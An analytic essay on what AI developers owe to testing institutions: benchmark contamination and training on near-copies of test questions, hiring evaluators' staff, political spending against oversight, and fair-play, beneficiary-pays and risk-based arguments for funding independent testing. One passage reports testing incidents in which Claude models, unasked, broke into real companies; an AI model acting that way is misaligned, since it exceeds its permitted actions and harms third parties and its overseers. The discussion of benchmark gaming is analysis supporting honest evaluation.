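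OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best scores on it had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, estimates that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This history is awkward, but OpenAI behaved well. It published the evidence against both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, in enough detail for others to check.

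The duty has to allow for honest mistakes. A developer must not deliberately train on a test's answers. It should also take reasonable care to keep them out of its training data, and say so if it finds them there. A developer that never checked is still at fault if checking would have been easy, even if it meant no harm.

### Training on material close to the test

There is a large grey area between memorising a test and learning the subject. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the word "benchmaxxing" for optimising a model for a benchmark without showing it the actual test questions, for example by writing thousands of similar ones. A developer might defend this by comparing it to practising for a driving test, which is how people learn to drive.

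The defence depends on whether the skill carries over. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested them on the other half. When four in every 10,000 training items were reworded questions, the rate they estimate for real training data, scores on the unseen half of one reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, but one was so hard that the model was nearly guessing, so that benchmark might have missed a real gain.

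The models were learning something, but much of it seems to have been how to do that particular benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicates a study that suggests the same thing. When researchers made small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. Some of the drop could be because the changed tasks were harder.

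Developers cannot reasonably be expected to remove everything that resembles a test question from their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one reworded equivalent of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. The best standard filter caught only 6.5 per cent of these equivalents. A ban on practice material would also stop people from teaching models useful things. But a developer can avoid writing training material to imitate a benchmark and then advertising the score as evidence of general ability. If it has trained a model for the test, it should say so or also report results on fresh questions.

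### Hiring an evaluator's best staff

Suppose a frontier developer hires the best five people from an evaluator with 30 employees. It pays them a fair wage and breaks no contract, but the evaluator has to cancel two projects. The developer has made the evaluator worse at its job for the developer's own benefit.

Hiring the five people must be permissible, even though the argument seems to forbid it. They are not the evaluator's property, and they have their own reasons to move. A rule against hiring them would hold down their pay to protect an institution that mostly benefits others. An agreement between developers not to recruit evaluators' staff would also be legally risky. In 2010 the US Justice Department made six technology companies, including Apple and Google, end agreements not to recruit one another's employees.

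Heath's approach sensibly treats offering somebody a better job as ordinary competition on price, and the evaluator's loss as like that of a shop whose customers prefer the one next door. If evaluators can't match the pay because too few people fund them, the remedy is more funding, and whether developers owe any of it is a separate question. Evaluators also hire from developers, as the British institute has from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

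Some hiring violates the duty. A developer might recruit an evaluator's team to stop an unwelcome report, or to learn what the evaluator knows about a rival. It might also hint at a job to someone who is assessing its models. Even a well-meant hint can do harm, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the company has a reason to go easy on it. The developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping recruits away from matters they handled in confidence, and by waiting until an assessment is finished before making an offer, which delays hiring by a few months at most.

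### Supporting oversight in public and opposing it with money

A developer can also weaken an institution through politics, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, faced such an accusation in 2026. He was one of six technology executives who signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement, in which their companies promised to work with "independent auditors". He and his wife Anna had also given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. A nonprofit affiliated with the group advertised for a national AI standard in place of separate state rules. Depending on how Congress wrote it, such a law could cancel requirements like Illinois's yearly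 independent audits.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* answers that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, that OpenAI neither directs the group nor can see into its operations, and that no outside political group speaks for the company. The statement followed a tense staff meeting in May and reassured some employees. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes the company's account. The Brockmans had promised $50 million, but by October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the second half, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from inside the company.

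OpenAI's answer is partly persuasive. A company doesn't control what its executives do with their own money, and OpenAI had separately asked for more funding for the American testing centre. Wanting independent auditors is also consistent with wanting a single national law. But Brockman signed the safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf, and outsiders can't easily tell which of his two positions the company would defend if they conflicted. The record justifies suspicion, though it doesn't show that OpenAI tried to weaken any particular institution.

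Rozen reports that Anthropic has also put money into politics, giving at least $40 million to a group on the opposite side from OpenAI in the argument over state laws. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI developers and key individuals at over $180 million before the midterm elections, about 60 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for 2025.

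A developer may argue against an oversight body that it thinks is badly designed. It often knows things that legislators don't, and if it argues in the open, others can reply. Heath derives a stricter rule, that firms should not oppose regulation that aims to correct market failures. Taken literally, this would silence a company with good evidence that a regulation would fail. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* also objects to Heath's approach, arguing that it misdescribes what has gone wrong when firms win harmful favours from the state, because the failure is the government's and not the market's.

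The duty covers a narrower set of cases. A developer violates it by spreading claims about an institution that it knows are false, or by praising the institution in public while working privately to cut its budget or powers. The praise makes the second case worse because it leads people to think the institution has a powerful supporter. A developer also violates the duty if it pushes to weaken a test only because its own model would fail, even if it does so openly. A rule against lying would not cover this last case, but Heath's theory does, because the developer wants to keep profits that depend on other people bearing its risks.

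### Why the duty binds every developer

In all of these cases, the duty depends on what happens to the people who rely on the institution, not on the developer's size or what it has received. A startup that has never used a public benchmark, and never will, still may not post the answers online or flood a leaderboard with fake votes. Gaining nothing from the benchmark wouldn't excuse this, just as not reading wouldn't excuse someone for damaging a library.

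Everyone can also fulfil this duty at the same time. There are no costs to divide, and a developer that does not damage the institution has fulfilled the duty completely, whatever its rivals do.

Size still affects how much care a developer should take. A large company's inflated score misleads more people, and the company can afford better checks. A small company may damage a benchmark without knowing it, for example by building its product on a public base model that had memorised the test. It can't be expected to search training data it has never seen. But if it advertises the score, it can at least look up whether anyone has found test leaks in the base model, and tell its customers if they have.

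## The duty to pay a fair share for benefits received

A developer can avoid damaging a testing institute and still leave others to pay for it. The usual complaint is that such a developer takes advantage of those who do pay. This complaint rests on the principle of fair play, also called the principle of fairness. Most debate over the principle concerns whether citizens have a duty to obey the law, but the principle also covers much smaller projects, such as a tenants' group trying to improve its building.

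### The argument

Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, credits the first concise statement to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in 1955. Hart held that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their liberty, those who have kept the rules can demand the same restraint from anyone who has gained by it. The political philosopher John Rawls added some conditions in 1964. The enterprise must be just and benefit its members, cooperating must cost each of them something, and a person who shirks must still be able to enjoy the benefits. (Otherwise nobody could free ride.) For AI developers, the argument goes like this:

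1. Several parties cooperate to sustain a shared institution.
2. The arrangement is fair and worth its cost.
3. The parties bear burdens to sustain it, such as fees, staff time or restraint.
4. A developer benefits from what they do.
5. So the developer owes its own share of the burdens.

A developer owes its fair share to the parties who bear the burden of supporting the institution, not to the public or the institution itself, so the duty doesn't apply until somebody has contributed.

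A published test result remains available to everyone after a developer quotes it in an advertisement, so it isn't obvious whom the free rider hurts. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, answers that the others have to pay more. Simmons thinks free riding can be wrong even when it leaves the others no worse off. He imagines a neighbourhood that bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents ignored the ban. In his view, a resident who waters anyway still takes advantage of the neighbours who obey. Arneson disagrees about such cases, because obeying the rule would benefit nobody. Their dispute matters little for fees, since an institute can always spend another contribution or charge the others less, but it would matter for a rule requiring reports that nobody reads.

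### Gifts and cooperative schemes

The premise that several parties are cooperating is harder to satisfy than it looks. Simmons argues that people with no sense of working on a common plan aren't in a cooperative scheme, even if their actions happen to help everyone. Arneson agrees that intentions matter, though he might also count people who would see themselves as cooperating if somebody explained the situation to them.

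A philanthropist who gives money to METR is not doing so as part of an arrangement in which OpenAI is expected to do its share. Arneson also holds that if a supplier could have negotiated a price and chose not to, the benefit is a gift. That seems to describe the British institute's free testing software. A California developer that uses the software may have reason to be grateful to British taxpayers, but it is hard to show that the developer is cheating them.

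The principle fits better where developers carry the burdens themselves. Four of them pay into the fund that the Frontier Model Forum manages, and companies lend experts to the committees that draft standards. The principle can also apply to non-financial burdens, such as disclosing incidents. Anthropic searched for its testing incidents in 2026 only after OpenAI had disclosed one. If developers come to disclose incidents regularly, a company that learns from its rivals' reports while hiding its own incidents will be a free rider in Hart's sense, because it won't be submitting to the rule that the others follow.

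### Three developers and a public address system

Suppose several developers and insurers jointly fund a testing institute. The institute charges fair fees and publishes its results, but three other developers pay nothing. The first quotes the results in its marketing. The second never mentions the institute, but it sells more because people trust AI products more when they know the products are tested. The third never asked for the institute and says it would do better if the institute didn't exist.

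On a literal reading of Hart, the advertiser and the bystander owe a share because they benefit, and so does the objector if it is wrong about its own interests. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought this was absurd. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined that your neighbours find a public address system and draw up a rota, under which each of the 365 adults spends a day playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. After 138 days your turn comes. You have sometimes opened the window to listen, and enjoyed it, but you would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thought you plainly owed nothing, and that the same was true of any such scheme you hadn't agreed to join, so by his standard none of the three developers owes anything.

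Nozick added that even if the broadcasts were worth slightly more to you than a day of your time, it would be strange to ask as much of you as of neighbours who love them. Simmons has a good answer, which is that a fair share need not be equal. The indifferent neighbour might owe an hour and the enthusiasts a day and a half. Similarly, the bystander's fee could be much smaller than the advertiser's.

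The example is persuasive partly because giving up a day of one's life is a large burden. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, notes that burdens like this are particularly onerous because they disrupt people's routines and can come close to forced labour. A company that pays a fee loses only money, which weakens Nozick's objection. The objection still has some force, because a company's owners can also reasonably resent a bill for something they never ordered.

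### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving one

Nozick's neighbour would have had to stay indoors with the windows shut to avoid the broadcasts. Simmons thinks the principle binds only people who accept a benefit. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer, you have received a benefit without accepting it. To accept a benefit, you must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

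Accepting a benefit is also different from consenting to the scheme that provides it. Simmons describes a neighbourhood that votes to dig a well after its tap water turns yellow. A resident called Jones refuses to take part, but once the others have dug the well, he takes some water home every night. He never agreed to the scheme, and nobody misses the water, but he is a free rider and owes a share. The advertiser is in much the same position, because it could have run its campaign without the institute's results and chose to use them.

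The bystander is a harder case. Simmons calls a benefit "open" if people can avoid it only with considerable inconvenience, like the safety that police patrols provide. The bystander could avoid benefiting from the public's trust only by leaving the industry. It accepts this benefit only if it understands that other companies' cooperation produces it and thinks it is worth the price. Simmons doubts that many citizens think of their governments this way, and a ten-person startup may never have thought about the benefit at all. But a large developer employs people to follow these matters, and if it has told legislators that outside testing is good for the industry and worth paying for, it has more or less admitted to accepting the benefit.

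Simmons knows that his view conflicts with ordinary feelings about free riders. His example is Willie, who lives in a neighbourhood where everyone else spends weekends tending the gardens. Willie likes the result, but he would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his free time. Most people would call him a free rider. But Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood all week, enjoys the gardens just as much, and nobody would ask him to weed. Simmons concludes that Willie owes nothing either, and that the ordinary feeling is a mistake.

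The comparison with Sam is clever, but its conclusion has an odd consequence for companies, since the bystander can avoid any obligation by never asking why its customers trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) describes a middle position, from the philosopher Richard Dagger, that might help. Many people take an active part in a cooperative practice without being fully aware that they are taking on an obligation, and Dagger thinks they still owe their share. On this view, a developer that sits on the institute's committees would owe its share even if nobody at the company had ever thought about fairness.

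### Benefits that nobody can refuse

Arneson rejects the requirement of acceptance altogether. Suppose farmers take turns guarding their valley against bandits. A farmer who lives there is safer whether he wants to be or not, so it makes no sense to ask whether he has accepted the protection. If he benefits but won't take a turn, he treats the others unfairly, even if he means no harm. Arneson compares this to taking someone's car without permission, which is wrong whatever the driver's motives. Arneson also imagines a robbery in which the cash register springs open and money lands in a passer-by's lap. The passer-by did nothing to get the money but would be wrong to keep it.

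On this view, the bystander owes a share even if it has never heard of the institute, though perhaps nobody should blame it for not knowing. The objector also owes a share if it benefits but is mistaken about its own interests.

The advertiser is a hard case for Arneson, although it looks like the worst of the three. He limits the principle to benefits from which the suppliers can't easily exclude anyone, because otherwise they could have bargained with the recipients first. The institute could have allowed only paying companies to use its name in advertisements. If the institute never tried to, the advertiser can say that the benefit was a gift.

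The philosopher Garrett Cullity raised the same difficulty with the case of a passenger who doesn't pay on a train that relies on an honour system. The operator could put up barriers, but the passenger still seems to be acting unfairly. Arneson replies that the honest passengers also produce a second good, the low fares that come from not having to pay for barriers and inspectors, and no passenger can be excluded from that good. If developers had an understanding that whoever quotes the institute's results also contributes to its funding, the advertiser would be exploiting it in the same way. Without such an understanding, Arneson's argument shows only that the advertiser owes something for the general trust that it and the bystander both enjoy.

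Klosko also drops the requirement of acceptance, but only for benefits that are important enough. He calls a good "presumptively beneficial" if everyone in a community needs it for an acceptable life, and physical security is one example. Suppose the people of a small territory introduce compulsory military service because their neighbours have announced that they will massacre them, and one inhabitant would prefer to carry on as usual. Hardly anyone would excuse him on the grounds that he never asked for an army. Klosko thinks Nozick's examples seem convincing because people could easily do without the broadcasts or the clean streets.

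Customers' trust in AI products helps the bystander's sales, but nobody needs it for an acceptable life, so on this version the bystander owes nothing for it. If the institute also helps to prevent engineered pandemics, it provides a benefit nobody can do without, but everybody shares that benefit, so it gives a developer no more reason to pay than any other business. Klosko allows a scheme that already provides something indispensable to add less important goods, as long as the whole package remains fair and worth its cost. An institute that tested for dangerous capabilities could therefore also test office software and ask for a contribution towards both.

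Klosko adds that the benefits must clearly outweigh the burdens for the community as a whole, and that a scheme with little chance of success creates no duty. For example, he doubts that the defenders of the Alamo, who faced a far stronger Mexican army in 1836, could have obliged a dissenter to stay and fight. Similarly, even a well-meaning evaluator can't show that developers are getting benefits that justify their contributions if its tests are too weak to catch a dangerous model.

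According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons later replied that Klosko's theory rests on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods, not on fairness. The objection has some force, because if the importance of security justifies the demand, it's unclear why it should matter that the person contributing also benefits from it. Klosko's best answer is that the reluctant soldier has to serve because the others are serving, and a duty that depends in this way on what other people are doing bears a mark of fair play.

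### Making an exception of oneself

Cullity (1995), in *Moral free riding*, tries to explain what makes free riding unfair. He thinks a fare-dodger on a half-empty bus acts unfairly, even if she harms nobody, because she gives herself the privilege of riding for free while depending on other passengers not to do the same.

A follower of Simmons will say that riding without paying is objectionable only because the passenger deliberately takes the ride. Cullity finds no satisfactory account of why the taking should matter. Calling it theft assumes that it was wrong, which the argument was meant to show. An intention to benefit can't be the problem, since paying passengers have it too. An intention to benefit without paying seems closer, but a passenger may board the bus meaning to pay, and decide to keep her money only after finding no conductor. Cullity therefore thinks it can also be unfair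 to refuse to pay for benefits that one never sought.

This argument is strong but not quite decisive, because the passenger who changes her mind still chooses to stay on the bus, whereas the bystander has no comparable choice unless it gives up its business.

To keep people from creating debts at will, Cullity tests a demand for payment by asking what would happen if we treated all relevantly similar demands as binding. He imagines leaving his shoes outside overnight and finding that elves have repaired them and left a bill. The work is worth the price, but he owes nothing, because nearly everybody would be worse off if people had to pay for every worthwhile service they hadn't ordered. An evaluator's invoice for testing a model uninvited and publishing a flattering report would fail for the same reason. If a group of fishermen stop polluting their lake, pay to clean it up and ask the one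 holdout to join them, their demand would pass, because everyone gains if people make fair sacrifices to protect a shared livelihood.

He adds two further conditions. The scheme must leave the person better off even after paying, and the person must not be raising a legitimate moral objection to it. When working out whether someone is better off, he counts only the benefits that the scheme is meant to produce. A fisherman who finds treasure in the belly of one of the newly healthy fish, for example, doesn't owe more for the clean-up. The bystander's extra sales therefore count if the institute's funders want to make the industry more trustworthy, but not if they want only to protect the public.

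The table gives the results for the three developers, assuming that the objector does benefit from the institute, whatever it says.

| Version | Advertiser | Bystander | Objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart, read literally | owes a share | owes a share | owes a share |
| Nozick | owes only if it agreed to pay | owes only if it agreed to pay | owes nothing |
| Simmons | owes a share | owes if it knows the source of the benefit and thinks it worth the price | owes nothing |
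| Arneson | owes for general trust, and for quoting results if there is an understanding about payment | owes a share | owes a share |
| Klosko | owes, because it sought the benefit | owes only if the institute also provides something indispensable | same as the bystander |
| Cullity | owes a share | owes if public trust is one of the institute's aims | same as the bystander, unless it has a legitimate moral objection |

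The case against the advertiser is the most secure, since only Nozick would excuse it completely. Philosophers haven't settled whether the bystander owes anything. The distinction may matter little in practice, because frontier developers commonly announce their test scores, which makes them advertisers.

### When the objector is right

If the objector really would do better without the institute, it gets no net benefit, and fair play gives it no reason to pay. But a company that expects a bill has a motive to understate what it gains, so its conduct is better evidence than its claims. An objector that quotes the institute's results to investors is accepting a benefit, as Jones does when he takes water from the well.

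An objector could reasonably argue that the institute stands in the way of a better one. Arneson partly agrees, since he thinks a scheme that blocks a significantly superior alternative is harmful and creates no obligations, but he also thinks a merely imperfect scheme can be good enough. Critics quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy find the principle too conservative because it binds people to whichever scheme started first. The encyclopedia's reply is that people who owe a share can still try to change the scheme. An objector that wants more tests of AI tutors and fewer of biological risk could pay its fee and argue for that change.

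A company that makes an unsafe model and loses customers when the institute exposes it could also object that it would do better without the institute, and it would be right. Its careful rival gains from the same tests. If companies owe a share only because they benefit, the careful company owes one and the careless company doesn't, which seems perverse.

Cullity's account partly resolves this problem. He thinks a cost counts against a scheme only if the people running it are morally answerable for it. If pollution control made the lake unsafe for swimming, the holdout could complain, but a fare-dodger who is later run over by a bus can't use the accident to justify not paying. Perhaps an institute isn't answerable for sales that a company loses because its customers learn the truth. But disregarding that loss doesn't mean the careless developer benefited. If it got no benefit from the institute,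 any duty it has to pay must come from something else, such as the risk it creates.

### Members, entrants and everyone else

The duty applies most easily to club goods, such as the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum share. Klosko treats these schemes as close to voluntary associations, since people join for the benefits and the other members can exclude them. A member that reads its rivals' warnings but withholds its own is therefore acting unfairly towards the other members, and probably breaking its word. A developer outside the Forum owes nothing for warnings it never sees. It may be slightly safer because members have fixed their own vulnerabilities, but Klosko sets aside such indirect benefits, like those a country gets from an orderly neighbour.

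Members can also owe it to one another to do something that, overall, they shouldn't do. Cullity remarks that a gangster can free ride on his own gang's extortion racket. If incumbents agreed to keep a standard expensive to shut out competitors, a member that quietly backed out might be treating the others unfairly. But the harm to outsiders would be a much stronger reason to back out than fairness would be to stay.

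Entrants have a stronger complaint when the rules favour incumbents. Suppose a certificate is worth $20 million a year to an established developer and $800,000 to a startup, and the certifying body charges each of them $1 million. The startup would lose $200,000 by paying, so it doesn't owe the fee. If the two companies split the $2 million in proportion to what they gain, the startup would pay about $77,000 and the incumbent about $1.92 million.

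Philosophers disagree about whether the startup owes even the $77,000 while the unfair rule remains. Rawls thought only just schemes create these obligations, and Klosko thinks an unfair enough distribution cancels them. Simmons thinks anyone who accepts a benefit owes something in proportion to it, however unfair the scheme, so the startup would owe a little if it used the certificate and nothing if it turned it down. He also thinks that the members an unfair scheme favours should carry most of its burdens, and that they have a reason to oppose it. Simmons's view seems the most sensible here, because an incumbent shouldn't be able to avoid paying its own share by pointing out that the rules are unfair to somebody else.

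An institute that helps prevent catastrophes benefits nearly everyone, so many people each owe a little for it. Taxes are the simplest way to collect these small shares. A developer that pays tax in a country with a publicly funded institute has already paid part of what it owes, just as a bakery there has. The principle of fair play could justify a special charge only for benefits that developers get and bakeries don't, such as credibility with customers and regulators. Nobody has measured these benefits, but they are probably small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, so the principle can't support the view that developers should pay for most public-interest testing.

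Owing a share also doesn't settle who may collect it. Arneson thinks any moral obligation may in principle be enforced, if the penalties are proportionate. Cullity is more cautious, because we would all be worse off if everyone could enforce their own complaints of unfairness. The fishermen may tell the holdout that he is behaving badly, but they may not seize his boat. Similarly, the companies that fund an institute can criticise a free rider, but only a government could impose a levy.

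### Gaining from somebody else's wrong

People sometimes confuse fair play with the beneficiary-pays principle, an idea from debates about who should bear the cost of climate change. Many of the people who burned fossil fuels in the past are dead, and others didn't know they were doing harm, so it's hard to make them pay. But some of the wealth they created still exists, and its present owners might owe something because they hold it.

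People usually acquire obligations by doing something. Butt gives the examples of promising to trim your neighbour's hedge and setting fire to it in *On Benefiting from Injustice*. In the later *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, Butt defends the view that people can also acquire obligations to the victims of an injustice just by benefiting from it, even involuntarily. Page (2012) applies a version of this view to states in *Give it up for climate change*, arguing that those which benefit most from the activities that cause climate change should bear the greatest burden. The philosopher Simon Caney is associated with a narrower idea, that living people may fairly bear the cost of their own early emissions to the extent that they benefited from them.

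*Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* (Duus-Otterstrom 2024) illustrates the principle with three café owners. Andrew wants to impress Clare, so he spreads a false rumour that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Lightning makes a tree outside Dave's café unusually beautiful, and his business grows by about as much. It would be odd for Clare and Dave to decide that both had simply been lucky and should split the cost of helping Betty. Duus-Otterstrom thinks Clare has a special reason to give up her gains, because Andrew's immoral plan succeeds if she keeps them. He concedes that it is harder to explain why the money should go to Betty, and that if Clare was barely getting by and Dave was rich, Dave might still be the one who ought to help.

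Others reject the principle completely. *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) argues that it is implausible both for climate change and in general. A common criticism is that, from Clare's point of view, her gain is luck just like Dave's.

Whoever is right about Clare, her case doesn't meet the conditions for fair play, because she and Andrew had no cooperative scheme and nobody bore a burden for her benefit expecting her to do the same. Conversely, the developers who fund a testing institute have done nothing wrong, so a company that benefits from their work isn't holding the proceeds of an injustice. The amount owed also differs. A developer that gains $5 million from an institute and owes a fair fee of $1 million may keep the other $4 million once it has paid. If it had gained the $5 million from a wrong, the argument would be for giving up all of it.

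The beneficiary-pays principle would matter if someone corrupted an institution. Suppose an incumbent bribes a tester to fail a startup's good model, and a second incumbent, which knew nothing about the bribe, gains the startup's customers. The second incumbent owes the tester nothing for the benefit, but once it learns what happened, it may owe the startup something.

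## Duties that do not depend on benefiting: creating risk, and supporting just institutions

Fair play imposes no duty on a careless developer that only loses from a testing institute, or on developers that never open one. Two other arguments might apply to these companies, one based on the risk that a developer creates and the other on everyone's supposed duty to support just institutions.

### Paying for the risk one creates

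Someone who digs a deep pit beside a public footpath should pay for a fence around it. He owes this whether or not the fence does him any good, and whether or not other people have fenced their own pits. The argument about AI developers has the same form:

1. Some AI models expose people to a risk of serious harm, and most of those people never agreed to it.
2. Keeping the risk acceptable takes precautions, including tests by somebody other than the developer.
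3. Anyone who exposes others to a risk for their own purposes should pay for reasonable precautions against it.
4. A developer that releases such a model exposes others to the risk for its own purposes.
5. So the developer should pay for the tests, and should pay more if it creates more risk.

Developers can object to paying for outside inspection, since they already test their own models and usually know more about them than outsiders do. The law and economics scholar Steven Shavell gives the best answer to this objection, although he was asking a different question.

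Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared two ways of preventing accidents, which are letting victims sue and setting safety rules in advance. In his model a company spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society does best if the company chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company that worries only about lawsuits will minimise

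x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is everything the company owns. The company can't lose more than y, however much harm it does. If y is less than h, or q is less than 1, it will take too little care.

Suppose an accident with a model would do $100 billion of harm, the developer is worth $10 billion, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the victims would sue. Suppose also that spending x million dollars on care leaves an accident probability of 1/(10x). Society would want the developer to spend $100 million, which brings the probability down to 1 in 1,000. The developer does best for itself by spending $20 million, which leaves it at 1 in 200. It saves $80 million on care and adds $400 million to the expected harm. (These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them.)

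The developer in this example knows exactly how dangerous its model is and still does too little. Shavell notes that even a large firm can often do more harm than it could pay for, and that victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. Both problems could easily arise with AI. People who fall ill in an epidemic may never learn that a chatbot helped someone start it. So the public has reason to want an outside check on even the best-informed developer, and the need for that check is one of the burdens the developer imposes on others.

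Kalkar and colleagues cite Shavell's work when they argue that companies should pay for independent testing. Their argument goes further than his, because his model doesn't include a testing institute or address who owes what. A fixed fee wouldn't make a developer more careful, since the developer would pay the same amount however careful it was. The institute's findings might make it more careful if a bad result could delay a release or put off customers. A charge that rose with the expected harm would also give developers a reason to take care. Economists have recommended such taxes since A. C. Pigou, although Shavell, in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that governments make limited use of them. To tax AI this way, a government would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe for each model, and nobody knows how to do that with any precision.

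The argument is weaker where lawsuits work well. In Shavell's model in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a company that is certain to be sued and can pay in full will take the right amount of care without safety rules. A business that loses money because of faulty accounting software can usually find the seller and sue, so there is less reason to make the seller pay for outside tests as well. Shavell says the choice between liability and regulation also depends on administrative costs and on differences in what companies and public authorities know.

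A regulator may know things about a risk that developers don't. Shavell extends his model to a case where a company knows its own circumstances but the regulator knows something about the risk that is relevant to every company. AI testing may be like this. A developer knows how customers use its model, but an institute that has tested twenty models may know more about how easily attackers get past the usual safeguards.

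### Risks that pass through other people

A developer could also deny that it creates the risk. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the criminal is to blame, and we don't charge hardware shops for policing just because burglars buy crowbars.

We treat a supplier of explosives differently from a hardware shop that sells crowbars. A crowbar adds little to what a burglar could do anyway, and the shop can't sell one that works only on the buyer's own door. Explosives add a great deal, and the supplier can check who is buying them. A developer whose model gives real help with making a pathogen is more like the explosives supplier, especially because it can train the model to refuse and can monitor how people use it. If the model gives no more help than a library would, the developer is more like the hardware shop and owes little.

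The excuse doesn't apply at all when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. In the testing incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, nobody had asked the Claude models to break into real companies.

### Developers whose models add little risk

On this argument, a company that trains a small model to read invoices owes almost nothing for tests of catastrophic risk, even if the company is very profitable, because the model can't design a weapon or break into a computer. The company might owe something under fair play if it advertises the institute's approval, but that would be a separate duty.

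Kalkar and colleagues agree that not every AI tool needs an outside evaluation. They would have lawmakers decide based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does without human involvement, and how many people it affects. They think the developer's own tests are enough for some products.

Charging everyone the same testing fee would be a mistake for much the same reason that Shavell gives about uniform safety rules. A regulator that can't tell how risky each company is has to set its standard for the average risk. Low-risk companies then have to take more care than is worthwhile, while high-risk companies can take too little. A flat fee would similarly overcharge the invoice company and undercharge the developer of a model that can find flaws in banking software.

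But somebody has to find out which models are low-risk, and every developer has a motive to say its own is. For the invoice model, a quick look at its size and training data might be enough. A general-purpose model needs proper tests, even if it passes them all. If its developer then complains that it has paid for a risk that didn't exist, the answer is that nobody, including the developer, could be sure of this before the tests. Similarly, a driver who shuts his eyes on a busy street endangers people even if he hits no one.

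### Dividing the cost by benefit and by risk

The imaginary institute from earlier costs $60 million a year, and the public gets most of the benefit. Suppose A's models create half of the risk that the institute checks. B is careful and creates only 5 per cent, while C is small but reckless and creates the other 45 per cent.

| Party | Benefit | Share of the cost by benefit | Share of the cost by risk |
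|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10.7 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 4.3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 2.1 | 27 |
| Public | 200 | 42.9 | 0 |

If everyone pays in proportion to benefit, the three developers pay 17.1 between them and the public pays the remaining 42.9. If everyone pays in proportion to the risk they create, the developers pay all of it, including 27 from C, for whom the institute is worth only 10. Fair play can hardly justify charging C this much, because most versions of it require a scheme to leave people better off after they have paid. The argument from risk can justify it because it doesn't depend on C benefiting. It would still apply if the institute cost 100 and the developers had to pay 20 more than they gained from it.

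The two methods give such different answers because the public's benefit consists almost entirely of avoided harm, and whether that counts as a benefit depends on the comparison. The public is 200 better off than if developers released the same models untested, but no better off than if nobody had created the risk. Similarly, people who walk past a fenced pit are as safe as they were before anyone dug it, so it would be unfair to charge them for the fence.

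If the institute instead told customers which chatbot writes the best emails, there would be no danger for anyone to pay for. The customers would be getting something new, so it would be reasonable to charge them for it.

There is a case for charging the public even when the institute does prevent harm. Most people use AI and want it to improve, so they are not just bystanders. Taxpayers help to pay for traffic police, even though drivers are the ones who endanger pedestrians, partly because nearly everybody gains from having roads. Developers also capture only some of the value of what they make. If they had to pay for all the risks and got no credit for the wider benefits, they might produce too little that is useful. And an institute may spend part of its budget on models whose developers it can't bill, such as a foreign company that gives its model away. It would be unfair to add that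 cost to A's share.

But many of the people at risk don't use AI, and none of them can opt out of a pandemic. Making developers pay also puts some of the cost into the price of the product, so the people who use it most will pay most. That seems fairer than charging taxpayers who don't use AI.

For tests of catastrophic risk, then, it makes more sense to start from the division by risk, and to ask the public to pay for any work that isn't due to a developer the institute can bill. But nobody could work out real shares as exact as those in the table. At present, the best an institute could do is sort models into a few broad classes of risk and charge each class a different fee.

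### The natural duty of justice

The first argument applies only to developers that have created a risk. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a duty without this condition. He called it a natural duty, meaning that people have it regardless of what they have agreed to, done or received.

In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, Waldron (1993) quotes Rawls's two-part statement of the duty. First, people must support and comply with just institutions that exist and "apply to us". Second, they must help to bring about just arrangements that don't exist yet, at least if they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves".

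The second part is useful when A, B and C are all waiting for one another and the institute never opens. None of them is free riding, but on Rawls's view they ought to help set it up if the cost is reasonable. Any division of the 60 that leaves each of them better off would clearly be reasonable. The duty could also require some sacrifice, but Rawls gave no figure for how much is too much, and a million dollars that a frontier developer could easily spare could bankrupt a startup.

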